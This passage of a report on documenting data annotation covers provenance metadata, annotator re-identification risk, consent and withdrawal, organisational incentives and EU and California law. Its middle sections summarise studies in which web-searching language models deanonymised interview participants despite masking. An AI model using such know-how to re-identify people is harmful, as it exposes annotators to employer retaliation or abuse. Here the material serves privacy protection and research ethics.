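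Hutchinson and colleagues also want people to record their reasons for a decision as they make it. Software usually leaves traces of what somebody did, but not why. They therefore recommend labelling tools with a built-in way to comment, and logs of all manual edits that people can read and search.

Their case rests mainly on an analogy with software engineering, and they acknowledge that the costs and benefits of such documentation need more empirical study. For labels, though, simple arithmetic shows that a summary can hide differences between groups. Suppose reviewers check 1,500 labels from women and 1,500 from men, change 240 of the 3,000, and the documentation reports an overrule rate of 8%. The rate would be the same whether they changed 120 labels from each group or 200 from women and 40 from men. In the second case, they overruled women 13.3% of the time and men 2.7%.

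The project could publish separate rates for women and men, but other readers may want them by region, by week or by instruction version. Readers can calculate all of these if they have the events, but not from the 8% alone.

### What Croissant covers

The industry consortium MLCommons developed Croissant, a standard format for describing machine learning datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, describes what each column means and specifies how software should load the data. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. That number is weak evidence that datasets include information about annotators, because repositories can generate much of the metadata automatically from existing descriptions.

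Croissant can already describe most of the seven tables. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) allows a table to have a key that identifies each row, and a column to refer to a key in another table. A column can also have an "annotation", which adds information about each of its values. One example links every label to the person who gave it and to that person's gender and age. An annotation could also attach C's reason to his label, but Croissant has no dedicated field for reasons, so software would process the reason as ordinary text.

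MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI (RAI), includes fields for the annotation platform, the number of labels per item, the annotators' demographics and how individual answers became final labels. Nearly all of these fields hold free text, and the worked examples apply them to whole datasets. The client could fill them in with "three labels per comment", "20 women and 20 men from five regions" and "reviewers changed 8% of checked labels". MLCommons expects projects to derive some of these summaries from information about individual records, which they can do only if they have kept it.

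NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has made some of the RAI fields compulsory for datasets submitted to one of its 2026 tracks. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal set that includes limitations, possible biases and intended uses. A project could probably meet this requirement without releasing any labelling events.

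### What PROV adds

MLCommons recommends recording the history of individual values with PROV, a general model for describing how something came about. PROV comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) distinguishes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as C's label. An activity is something that happens over time, such as C's labelling session. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or software, bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions.

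PROV's actedOnBehalfOf relation also links an agent who carries out a task to another agent that keeps some responsibility for the result. In W3C's example, a programmer acts on behalf of a researcher, who acts on behalf of a funder. The first link has the type "line-management" and the second has the type "contract". In the toxicity project, the reviewer acts on behalf of the vendor under an employment contract, and the vendor acts on behalf of the client under a commercial contract.

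This relation helps trace a decision back to the client, but it can't show who had power over whom. C and the reviewer both act on behalf of the vendor, so their links look the same, although only the reviewer could change C's label. W3C explicitly leaves open how much responsibility each agent in such a chain bears. The project has to add a record of what each role allowed a person to do.

W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) provides the terms that software uses for these relations. Two of them, wasRevisionOf and wasInvalidatedBy, fit an overruled label badly despite their names. wasRevisionOf is for a new version that keeps substantial content from the original, such as a second edition of a book, but a label changed from "not toxic" to "toxic" keeps nothing of the original. wasInvalidatedBy marks the end of an entity's existence or usefulness, but C's label is still good evidence of what C thought.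 It would be better to define a new relation, "overruled", as a special case of PROV's broader wasDerivedFrom.

| Fact to record | Existing term | What the project has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | Croissant table with a key | What else annotators could see |
| The label and who gave it | Croissant Label, PROV wasAttributedTo | Nothing |
| When they gave it | PROV generatedAtTime | Nothing |
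| Instructions in force | PROV hadPlan | Version number |
| Role | PROV hadRole | Names of the roles and what each allows |
| Vendor and client | PROV actedOnBehalfOf | Type of relationship |
| Overruling | PROV wasDerivedFrom | "Overruled" relation and its ground |
| Reason | Croissant annotation | Form of the reason and when the project asked for it |
| Repeated label | None | Link to the first showing |
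| Outside event | Croissant table with dates | Description and affected topics |

For an outside event, the project only needs to record the date. It should not use PROV's influence relation to connect the event to a label, because that would assert that the event affected the label, which is what an analyst would be trying to find out.

Anyone can add terms to a Croissant file, but other people's software cannot interpret a term like "overruled" unless somebody programs it to. The project therefore has to publish a definition of each new term with the data. It should also say who kept the log, because a reader may trust a vendor's account of its own reviewers less than one that the client or an outside researcher kept. PROV can record this in a "bundle", a set of records that has its own author and date.

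### How few details single someone out

Suppose the toxicity project employs 40 people from five regions, of two genders and in four roles. These categories have 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 possible combinations, or one person each on average, but some will be empty and others will have several people. If the 40 people were spread at random, each would have a chance of (39/40)³⁹, or about 37%, of being the only one in their combination, so about 15 people would be alone in theirs. Adding three age bands would raise that number to about 29. Timestamps and writing style could distinguish people further.

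Roles are rarely spread so evenly, so a record of authority mainly exposes the people who have it. Suppose there are 34 annotators, four reviewers, one quality analyst and one team leader. The analyst and the team leader can be identified by role alone. If the records also include region and gender, with ten possible combinations, about three of the four reviewers would be the only person in their role with their combination, but only about one of the 34 annotators would be.

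If only one annotator has a particular combination of recorded characteristics, someone who knows the staff, such as a colleague or manager, could often name that person, though a stranger could not do so from the combination alone.

Timestamps narrow the search further if a persistent identifier links them to the same person. Suppose the vendor randomly assigns each person to one of four shifts every day. A manager with the rota can use one timestamp to cut 40 candidates to about 10. Timestamps from two days cut them to about three, and timestamps from three days identify the person more than half the time.

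If the vendor's system logged who labelled which comment, the vendor can look up I-2051 and find C without working any of this out. No change to the published file will hide his label or his reason from an employer with such a log. Annotators who want to criticise the vendor need a way to do so outside its system, and the project should not publish those criticisms next to individual labels.

### What re-identification studies have found

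Research has long shown that people can still be identified after their names are removed from a dataset. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. It also cites work that identified people from film ratings, phone locations and card payments.

Two medical papers are more reassuring. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) reports that only 2 of 3,662 participants in eight brain-imaging datasets were potentially identifiable from the accompanying metadata. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels from clinical experts usually carries little risk. But this assumes random identifiers and only loose links to institutions and timestamps, conditions that a dataset with reasons, exact times and employers doesn't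 meet.

Free text is the hardest part of a record to release safely. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and a model with web search then looked for the publications. It found the right publications for six interviews, and Li confirmed these matches by hand. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

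Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true share could be higher, because nobody can tell from the dataset how many people the search missed.

To test attacks against known answers, they had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. This is a poor estimate of the risk to annotators, many of whom have no web page about their work. It shows more about how well different defences work:

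- Wen and Li masked names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them.
- Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. A dataset of reasons can't use this defence without inventing evidence.
- Telling the models to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

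A single reason for a toxicity label is much shorter than an interview and will seldom identify anyone. But a persistent identifier links all the reasons an annotator writes, and together they could identify her. The interviewees in Wen and Li's dataset spoke about 800 words each, and an annotator who writes 80 reasons of ten words has written as much. Most of those words will be about the comments, but annotator A might mention her ethnic group in one reason, her home town in another and a former job in a third. Li saw a similar effect in the interviews, where details from several answers together made a project identifiable.

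The consequences of being identified also differ between projects. In *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), 20 student assistants labelled photographs of animals that look alike. The public dataset contains their individual labels, timestamps and questionnaire answers, with about 2,600 labels per person on average. A classmate might recognise one of the students, but would mainly learn how well that student can tell similar animals apart. Identifying C would show his manager that he keeps rejecting the client's rule, and identifying A could expose her to abuse for the reasons she gave.

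### Anonymity, withdrawal and follow-up

An annotator may want to stay anonymous but still be able to withdraw her labels later, and the researchers may want to invite her back in six months. Withdrawing labels and re-inviting annotators both require a link between people and their answers, as in the *CrowdWorkSheets* example. If the vendor keeps that link, it can handle both requests, but it can also look up who criticised a client.

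A trustee outside the vendor, such as a university, could instead keep the list linking names to pseudonyms, and the research team would have only the pseudonyms. When C wants to withdraw, he writes to the trustee, who tells the team to delete P17's rows. The trustee can also send follow-up invitations. This arrangement works only if annotators log in through the trustee from the start, because a vendor that assigns the pseudonyms already knows whose they are.

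A simpler option is to give each annotator a secret code and keep no list of names. Anyone who presents the code can withdraw the labels or continue the study. Some people will lose their code, especially over several months, and will then be unable to do either. Both designs still link all of a person's labels, so they hide C's name but not the patterns that could reveal it.

Withdrawal also affects labels that other people gave. If the project deletes C's label and the reviewer's correction of it, A's "toxic" and B's "not toxic" are tied. If it keeps the correction, the comment stays labelled toxic because of a review of a label that no longer exists. The project should choose a rule before anyone withdraws. Leaving an empty row marked "withdrawn" keeps the overrule rates correct without keeping C's answer.

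After publication, withdrawal can only be partial because, as Hutchinson and colleagues point out, nobody can delete every copy of a dataset once others have it. The project can still remove C from later versions. It should give the corrected dataset a new version number, so that researchers know why their results no longer match exactly. A fair arrangement would give annotators a fixed period, such as 60 days after their last label, to withdraw before anything is published.

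People can give consent without understanding these limits. Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the removal of such details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interview script for the general workforce had promised that answers would not be "personally attributed to you", which participants could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

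A project can reduce such misunderstandings by showing annotators an example of the exact row it plans to publish, including the reason, role and date. It should do this before asking questions about their identity, which some people already find distressing.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects | What analysis it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser categories | People with rare combinations of details | Comparisons between the merged regions or roles |
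| Paraphrased reasons | Writing style and personal details | Study of wording, and checks for copied or model-written reasons |
| Separate keys | Names, if somebody leaks the labels | Very little, though outsiders cannot contact annotators themselves |
| Controlled access | Sensitive fields, from the general public | Open checking of results by anyone who wants to |
| Delayed release | Annotators who still depend on the vendor or client | Use of the data while it is current |

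**Coarser categories.** Merging five regions into two and four roles into "annotator" and "checker" leaves eight combinations of region, role and gender, with an average of five people in each. The six checkers would be spread over four of these combinations, and one or two of them would probably be the only checker in theirs. The project could omit the checkers' region and gender, but then nobody could study whether reviewers from one region overrule annotators from another.

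The first question is whether the analysis needs those details. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges developers to publish annotators' demographics where they can do so responsibly. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) warns that such information can be irrelevant to a task and violate privacy. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), survey answers about people's online preferences helped predict their ratings and were less invasive than demographic questions. Such answers help with predicting labels, but finding out whether reviewers overrule women more often than men requires a record of annotators' gender.

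Annotators' consent can justify releasing more detail about them. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) gives each annotator a random identifier but publishes their age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity with their agreement. The identifier hides the account name, but a rare combination of those four details could still identify someone.

**Paraphrased reasons.** A's reason, "People say this about my ethnic group, and worse usually follows", could become "has personal experience of the phrase as hostile". This keeps the argument and removes the clue to her identity. Masking only the word "ethnic" would not remove that clue, judging by how badly masking worked for Wen and Li. But a paraphraser can change the meaning or add to it, as the language model in the AXLE experiment sometimes did. Annotators should therefore approve the paraphrase, and the project should keep the original under restricted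 access.

**Separate keys.** Every project that follows people over time should store the key linking names to records separately from the records, which takes little work. This is weak protection on its own, because Li identified interviewees without a list of names.

**Controlled access.** Researchers apply for access, explain what they want to study and agree not to identify anyone. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend repositories that offer different levels of access, such as Harvard's Dataverse and the University of Michigan's ICPSR. Croissant can record conditions of use, such as "non-commercial research only", in a form that software can check, but this will not stop someone who ignores them. Whoever approves applications must be able to refuse those from the vendor and the client.

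Delaying release until an annotator's contract ends makes it harder for her employer to punish her for a published reason. But she may become easier to identify in the meantime. Li notes that more of the scientists' work will appear in print and that search tools will improve. A delay therefore shouldn't replace the other protections.

The toxicity project could combine several of these. Its public file would include all four events for C's label, with his pseudonym, the week instead of the day, "annotator" or "checker" as the role, and a category such as "not aimed at a protected group" as the reason. Readers could then see that a checker overruled him and that he gave the same answer two weeks later. Approved researchers could also see his own words, the exact times and his demographic details. Only the trustee would have his name.

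Before publishing, the project should ask someone who knows the staff to try to identify people from the public file. It should also give each annotator's combined reasons to a model with web search and check both what the model finds and what it answers, because models in Wen and Li's tests often found a name but withheld it. The project should host this model itself, since sending the reasons to an outside company would disclose them. The model's search queries could still reveal some details to the search provider, so the test should use the text intended for publication, not the restricted originals.

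## Getting organisations to make and keep the records

The toxicity project's tables and access rules are useful only if the client and the vendor fill in the tables, keep them and pay for the time this takes. Published research gives some idea of how much people record when they have little obligation to.

### What 1,603 papers reported

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited papers published between 2018 and 2025 at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation", found 1,995 candidates, of which 1,603 had usable descriptions of human annotation. These papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, since one paper can include several. For example, students may build a dataset and crowd workers may then rate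 a model's answers.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read every paper and filled in 26 categories for each task. The researchers tested it on 72 tasks from 41 other papers, for which people had filled in the same categories and settled their disagreements. It matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2%). But the researchers had dropped 20 of the original 61 test papers because their tasks were too hard to count or describe, so the model may have made more mistakes on complicated papers in the main audit.

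| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Most papers report where their annotators came from, but only a third release the rules the annotators followed. Without those rules, nobody outside the project can judge whether a reviewer who overruled an annotator was correcting a mistake.

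The figures for recruitment, expertise and guidelines are rough, because people also agreed less about these categories than about pay or demographics. All the rates may be too high for the field, since the keyword search favoured papers that emphasise annotation. The rates also cover only what papers report, and a team may have trained its annotators carefully without mentioning it.

Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where the annotators' background matters most, were no better documented overall. Tasks that rated the output of models were consistently worse documented than tasks that created datasets. The audit checked whether somebody settled disagreements, but not whether the project collected annotators' reasons or repeated any labels, so its results can't show how common those records are.

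#### The 2022 checklist

In 2022, ACL venues introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To see whether reporting improved, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score, the number of details it reported divided by the number that applied to it. They then fitted an interrupted time series, a model that compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. In its usual form, the model is:

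score = a + b × year + c × after + d × years since 2022

Here "after" is 0 until 2021 and 1 from 2022 onwards, and "years since 2022" stays at 0 until then. The value of c is the jump in scores in 2022, and d is the change in the yearly rate of improvement. The researchers found only a modest jump. Scores kept rising after 2022, but more slowly than before.

This doesn't show that the checklist failed. The ACL checklist was based on one that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2021, and some kinds of study improved sharply around that year. If authors were already responding to the NeurIPS version, the trend before 2022 would look steeper and the ACL checklist's effect would look smaller by comparison. With only four years on each side, one unusual year can make a large difference. The score also can't rise above 1, so a steep trend has to flatten eventually.

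Scores for dataset creation flattened at about the same time, so a growing share of badly documented model evaluations doesn't explain the slowdown by itself. To estimate the checklist's effect, researchers would need to compare similar venues that did not adopt one. The audit also gives little information about commercial datasets, since companies publish papers about only some of them.

The method could still help with enforcement. The extraction cost €8,300, or about €3.10 per task. A conference could run the method on every submission and ask authors about missing details before publication. This would show whether a paper mentions training or guidelines, but not whether its description is accurate.

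### Who should write the record

For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues spent two and a half years working out with annotators and managers what such documents should contain. They worked with the same Buenos Aires and Sofia vendors as in the 2019 fieldwork, using 33 interviews and running five online workshops in late 2021. By then the Sofia vendor was passing 90% of its projects to workers in Syria recruited by a partner organisation.

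Both vendors had already drafted templates. In Buenos Aires, team leaders kept a wiki for each project, recording its tools, processes and lessons. In Sofia, managers filled in forms about the scope of the work, the finished dataset and any problems afterwards. Participants in the Sofia vendor's workshops concluded that its forms served managers and clients but ignored annotators. The forms were also in English, which most of the Syrian workers did not speak.

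One exercise showed how hard it is for clients to guess what annotators want to know. Three clients, all researchers at a Nordic university, played annotators and wrote down what they would ask. They listed label definitions, borderline cases and the required precision. The actual annotators then added how much they would earn, whether the data could harm the people in it, and whether violent or offensive material could harm the annotators themselves.

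| Group | What they wanted documented |
|---|---|
| Annotators for the Sofia vendor | Pay, team size, difficulty, standards for rejecting work, warnings about disturbing material |
| Annotators in Buenos Aires | The client's expectations, quality standards, how the project had changed |
| Both groups of annotators | Who the client was, what the product would do, a dated log of updates, lessons from finished projects |
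| Clients | Label definitions, borderline cases, precision, up-to-date instructions |

The differences between the two groups of annotators come from how the vendors paid them. The Sofia vendor split each client's payment equally among the team, so each annotator earned less on a larger team. The Buenos Aires workers had fixed salaries, but their performance reviews depended on meeting clients' standards.

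The evidence about clients is thinner. The Buenos Aires vendor repeatedly declined to invite a client to its workshops. The researchers interviewed people who commission annotation, but much of what they report about clients' wishes comes from vendor staff. One team leader said she had to work out what the client might want before she could decide what to document.

Miceli and colleagues summarise the annotators' requests as ten questions, none of which is about why an annotator chose a particular label. The annotators wanted information that would help them do the work and get paid fairly. Rationales and repeated labels mainly help the people who use the dataset, so organisations can't expect annotators to supply them as a favour.

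In the toxicity project, no single party could write the whole record. The client knows why it dropped "borderline", the vendor knows who changed C's label, and C knows that he was thinking of football. Each should describe its own part, and the labelling software should log the events. Where the accounts conflict, the project should keep both. Miceli and colleagues recommend preserving disagreements because a negotiated text tends to favour whoever has more power.

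Workers can also make records without the vendor. In the African supply-chain project mentioned earlier, a data workers' union and PersonalData.IO worked together for seven months from August 2024. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* reports that they agreed how to divide the external funding, met weekly and wrote the consent form together. The union then sent a questionnaire through its own network. Such a group can document pay and subcontractors, but it has no access to the vendor's log of labels.

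### Why organisations resist

Records take time to make. When the Buenos Aires vendor expanded its documentation, a team leader described going "from not documenting at all to documenting everything". The vendor's largest client kept adding requirements, while the vendor did most of the work. The researchers told the vendor's management that the burden of the extra records was falling on its workers.

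The burden is worse for people paid per label. If an annotator who earns 2.25 pence a label also has to spend 45 seconds writing a reason for each one, without extra pay, her earnings fall from £9 an hour to £1.50.

**Confidentiality.** Clients often asked the Buenos Aires vendor to restrict information about their projects, so its managers kept the wikis vague or limited who could open them. When annotators asked for the full versions, the managers told them the information was sensitive. The Sofia vendor built a database of all its past projects and at first shared it only with its managers and the relevant clients.

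A confidentiality agreement should specify which facts are secret and from whom. The client may have a good reason to hide an unreleased product from competitors, but the annotators need to know that they are training a comment filter. An auditor may need to see the client's name even if the public does not.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law on training data by claiming trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that training datasets and their use are valuable because they are not public. Brittain's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found the trade-secret claim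 too abstract. The ruling was preliminary, and the case was before a federal appeals court in July, when the Knight Institute announced a brief supporting transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The case for confidentiality is stronger for some annotation records than for others. Detailed guidelines can reveal how a client plans to distinguish its product. A competitor would learn little of use from knowing that the client's policy manager has the final say in disputes, or that reviewers changed 8% of checked labels.

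Annotators had reason to be cautious about what they contributed to a record, although the workshops produced no direct evidence that either vendor had punished anyone for it. In 2019, the Buenos Aires vendor counted each worker's errors and displayed everyone's performance on a scoreboard that the whole company could see. A vendor could easily use a log of overruled labels for such a scoreboard. The Buenos Aires vendor also declined to let the researchers hold a session without managers, citing scheduling problems. The Syrian workers did have a session without managers, and they talked mainly about earning a living wage, although the planned subject was documentation.

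A client describing its own power will usually prefer a flattering description. To explain the new rule in week five, for example, it would probably write "We refined the definition after a quality review" rather than "We told the vendor to count veiled insults as toxic, and nobody consulted the annotators", though the two could both be true. Dates, counts and lists of who can change a label leave less room for flattering descriptions. The vendor's account can add detail, but the vendor depends on the client for its next contract, so annotators need a separate way to contribute.

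### The business case

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, suggest four reasons why companies might document how they make data: to preserve knowledge, hold business partners to their agreements, make audits possible and satisfy regulators. They base these reasons on fieldwork and thirty interviews, and do not estimate how much money documentation would save a company.

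The best-supported reason for organisations to keep records is to protect themselves in disputes. At the Sofia vendor, a manager explained that written instructions stopped clients from introducing requirements that nobody had mentioned before. The Buenos Aires vendor kept its log of clients' changes as "insurance". Both companies evidently found such records worth paying for, although neither study describes a dispute that a record settled.

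A reader of the dataset needs more records than this motive encourages a vendor to keep. The vendor has good reason to save every version of the client's instructions, but little reason to record that its own reviewer overruled C without asking him, or that its managers stopped 12 of 14 objections from reaching the client.

The argument that records help organisations retain knowledge is weaker. Staff turnover was high in Buenos Aires, and managers hoped that new workers would learn from old projects. But some annotators at the workshop did not know that they could read other projects' wikis, and others did not think to look there. Several said that they lacked access or that the pages were out of date.

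The value of traceability depends on the price of a label. Suppose annotators gave 20,000 of the 30,000 toxicity labels before the new rule, and the client wants those redone. Version numbers let the vendor repeat only those 20,000, when it may otherwise have to repeat all 30,000. At 2.25 pence a label, this saves £225, which would barely pay for setting up the system. At 90 pence, the earlier estimate for labelling a dialogue, it saves £9,000.

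Companies that label medical scans or long documents have a financial incentive to keep instruction versions and dates. They have much less incentive to record annotators' reasons and who held authority, because the people who benefit are often outside the company. A funder, conference, client or law would have to require those records and, ideally, fund them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

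#### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed data rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a promotion. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires suitable "data governance and management practices" for training, validation and test data. These practices must cover data preparation, including annotation, labelling and aggregation, as well as possible biases and assumptions about what the data measure.

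Annex IV lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. In May 2026, before the latest amendments, the European Commission's *Annex IV* page included "labelling procedures" and the origin of the data, where relevant. It also listed the rationale for key design choices, a description of changes to the system, and test reports signed by the people responsible.

The client's reason for dropping "borderline" could arguably count as the rationale for a design choice. But the text does not require annotators' reasons, repeated labels or the name of whoever overruled a label. A provider could describe its labelling procedure as "three annotators, review of a sample, majority vote" and omit what happened to C's label.

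These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the difficulties in applying the duties to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. The law also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

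The documentation is not public. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* describes its main readers as national authorities and the organisations that deploy the system. Annotators get no right to read or correct it.

The Act also requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A provider could take this as a reason to delete minority labels, many of which may be defensible readings. If the provider kept the individual labels and the reasons for each change, these records would help it show which labels it had treated as errors and why. The forthcoming standards could require such evidence, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply.

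National guidance can go further than the Act. *Data and data governance guideline*, from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, recommends that reports on data quality give the time of each check and name whoever carried it out, evaluated the results and received the report. This is close to a record of roles, but the guide's sample report covers only the quality checks. In the guide's example, data scientists label which employees deserve promotion, using criteria agreed with the human resources department, and the report would not show who settled a disagreement about one employee.

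#### Public summaries in the EU and California

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists these rules as applying from 2 August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers the main sources of data, such as public datasets and scraped websites, and how the provider dealt with copyright and illegal content, but it does not require annotators' reasons for their labels.

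California's AB 2013, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, including data used for testing and fine-tuning. For labelled data, the summary must describe "the types of labels used". It must also give the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, and any cleaning or modification and its purpose. Systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or federal defence are exempt.

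| Rule | Reasons | Change over time | Institutional roles | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Only for design choices | Only changes to the system | Only signatures on test reports | Authorities and deployers |
| EU training summary | No | No | No record of who set or changed labels | Everyone |
| California AB 2013 | Only the purpose of cleaning or modification | Only dates of collection and first use | Only sources or owners of datasets | Everyone |

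A developer could comply with AB 2013 by writing "toxic and not toxic" under types of labels. The toxicity filter probably falls outside all of these rules. It does not generate text, it is not a general-purpose model, and the AI Act does not list comment moderation as a high-risk use. The client would then keep the three records only if it chose to or if a contract required it.

### A minimum for three kinds of project

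#### A small academic project

Suppose two researchers pay five students to label a few thousand comments. They don't need a trustee or a special database, but they should keep the following.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every individual label, with a pseudonym and a timestamp | Software can save these at almost no cost, and nobody can reconstruct them later |
| The full text of each version of the guidelines, with dates | Readers need to know which rule an annotator was following |
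| The original label whenever a researcher changes it, with the ground | Students may not want to argue with someone who pays or marks them |
| A page on who set the categories, who settled disputes, and the students' pay, training and languages | These facts take an hour to write down and are often missing from papers |
| One-sentence reasons for 200 randomly chosen labels | They can reveal an unclear rule for about £22.50 at the earlier rates |
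| 50 random labels repeated by each student after two weeks | This takes under eight minutes per student and gives a rough measure of consistency |

Fifty repeats are too few to detect most drift. If a student changes their answer on a quarter of them, the true rate could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower.

A shared document is enough for notes about decisions. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes how the organisers of World Wide Dishes, a project on food from different cultures, discussed feedback in a running document while they built their collection system. Four months after data collection ended, nine of them wrote structured reflections. The running document better shows what people thought at the time, but the later reflections can cover problems that only became clear at the end.

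#### A vendor contract

A client that hires a vendor should keep the same records, but it can't rely on goodwill or conversations in a shared office. The contract should include these terms:

1. **The vendor delivers the event log with the labels, and both parties keep a copy for a fixed period.** Otherwise the record may disappear when the vendor closes a project or goes out of business.
2. **The client pays for time spent on reasons, repeated items and documentation.** Without this, the cost falls on annotators who earn money by the piece.
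3. **The client sends every change to the instructions in writing, with a date and the role of whoever requested it.** The vendor can then defend itself if the client complains, and readers can trace a rule to its source.
4. **Annotators learn the pay, the purpose, the standards for rejection and any disturbing content before they accept the work.** They can then decide whether to take the job, and they have less need to guess what the client wants.
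5. **The client receives annotators' objections through someone who can't reject their work, and replies to them.** Managers at the vendor have an interest in stopping complaints that might annoy a customer.
6. **Nobody uses reasons, repeated labels or individual overrule rates to set pay or rank workers.** Annotators who fear for their income will write what the reviewer wants to read.
7. **The confidentiality clause lists what is secret and allows annotators to discuss their working conditions.** A vague clause encourages managers to withhold everything.
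8. **Subcontractors accept the same terms.** The Sofia vendor's workers in Syria show how easily the people who do the labelling can end up two companies away from the client.

Under the sixth term, the vendor can still retrain someone who misreads a rule or stop paying someone who clicks at random. It should judge such cases using test items whose answers are clear from the written rules.

#### A high-stakes system

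If a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, other people must be able to investigate its labels after something goes wrong, so the project needs all the records above and some stronger ones.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| A complete decision trail for every label, including checks that changed nothing | Nobody can predict which labels will matter in a later complaint |
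| A written ground for every overruling | An investigator must be able to separate corrections from changes of policy |
| Reasons for all disputed labels and a random sample of the rest | The disputes show where the rules are unclear, and the sample catches people who agree for different reasons |
| Enough anchor items to detect drift, and a bridging set for each change of rules | A shift in standards could treat similar applicants or patients differently |
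| An index that links each record to the relevant legal requirement | A regulator with limited time has to be able to find the labelling procedure |
| A statement from annotators that the client and vendor cannot edit | The organisations with authority should not be the only ones to describe how they used it |
| An outside audit of the log | A client or vendor may leave out decisions that make it look bad |

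The client should pay for the audit, but a regulator or another independent body should choose the auditor. The auditor could observe 60 reviews as they happen and check a month later whether the log records them correctly. If it records all 60 correctly, fewer than about 5% of such entries are probably missing or wrong. Reviewers may be more careful while someone is watching, so the auditor should also compare the log with old backups and interview annotators who have left the vendor.

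The client should keep the records for as long as the system is in use and for several years afterwards, because people may discover only later that a decision harmed them. Names and other identifying details need a shorter retention period. Once annotators can no longer withdraw their labels and nobody plans to contact them again, the trustee can delete the list that links names to pseudonyms and leave the decision trail intact.
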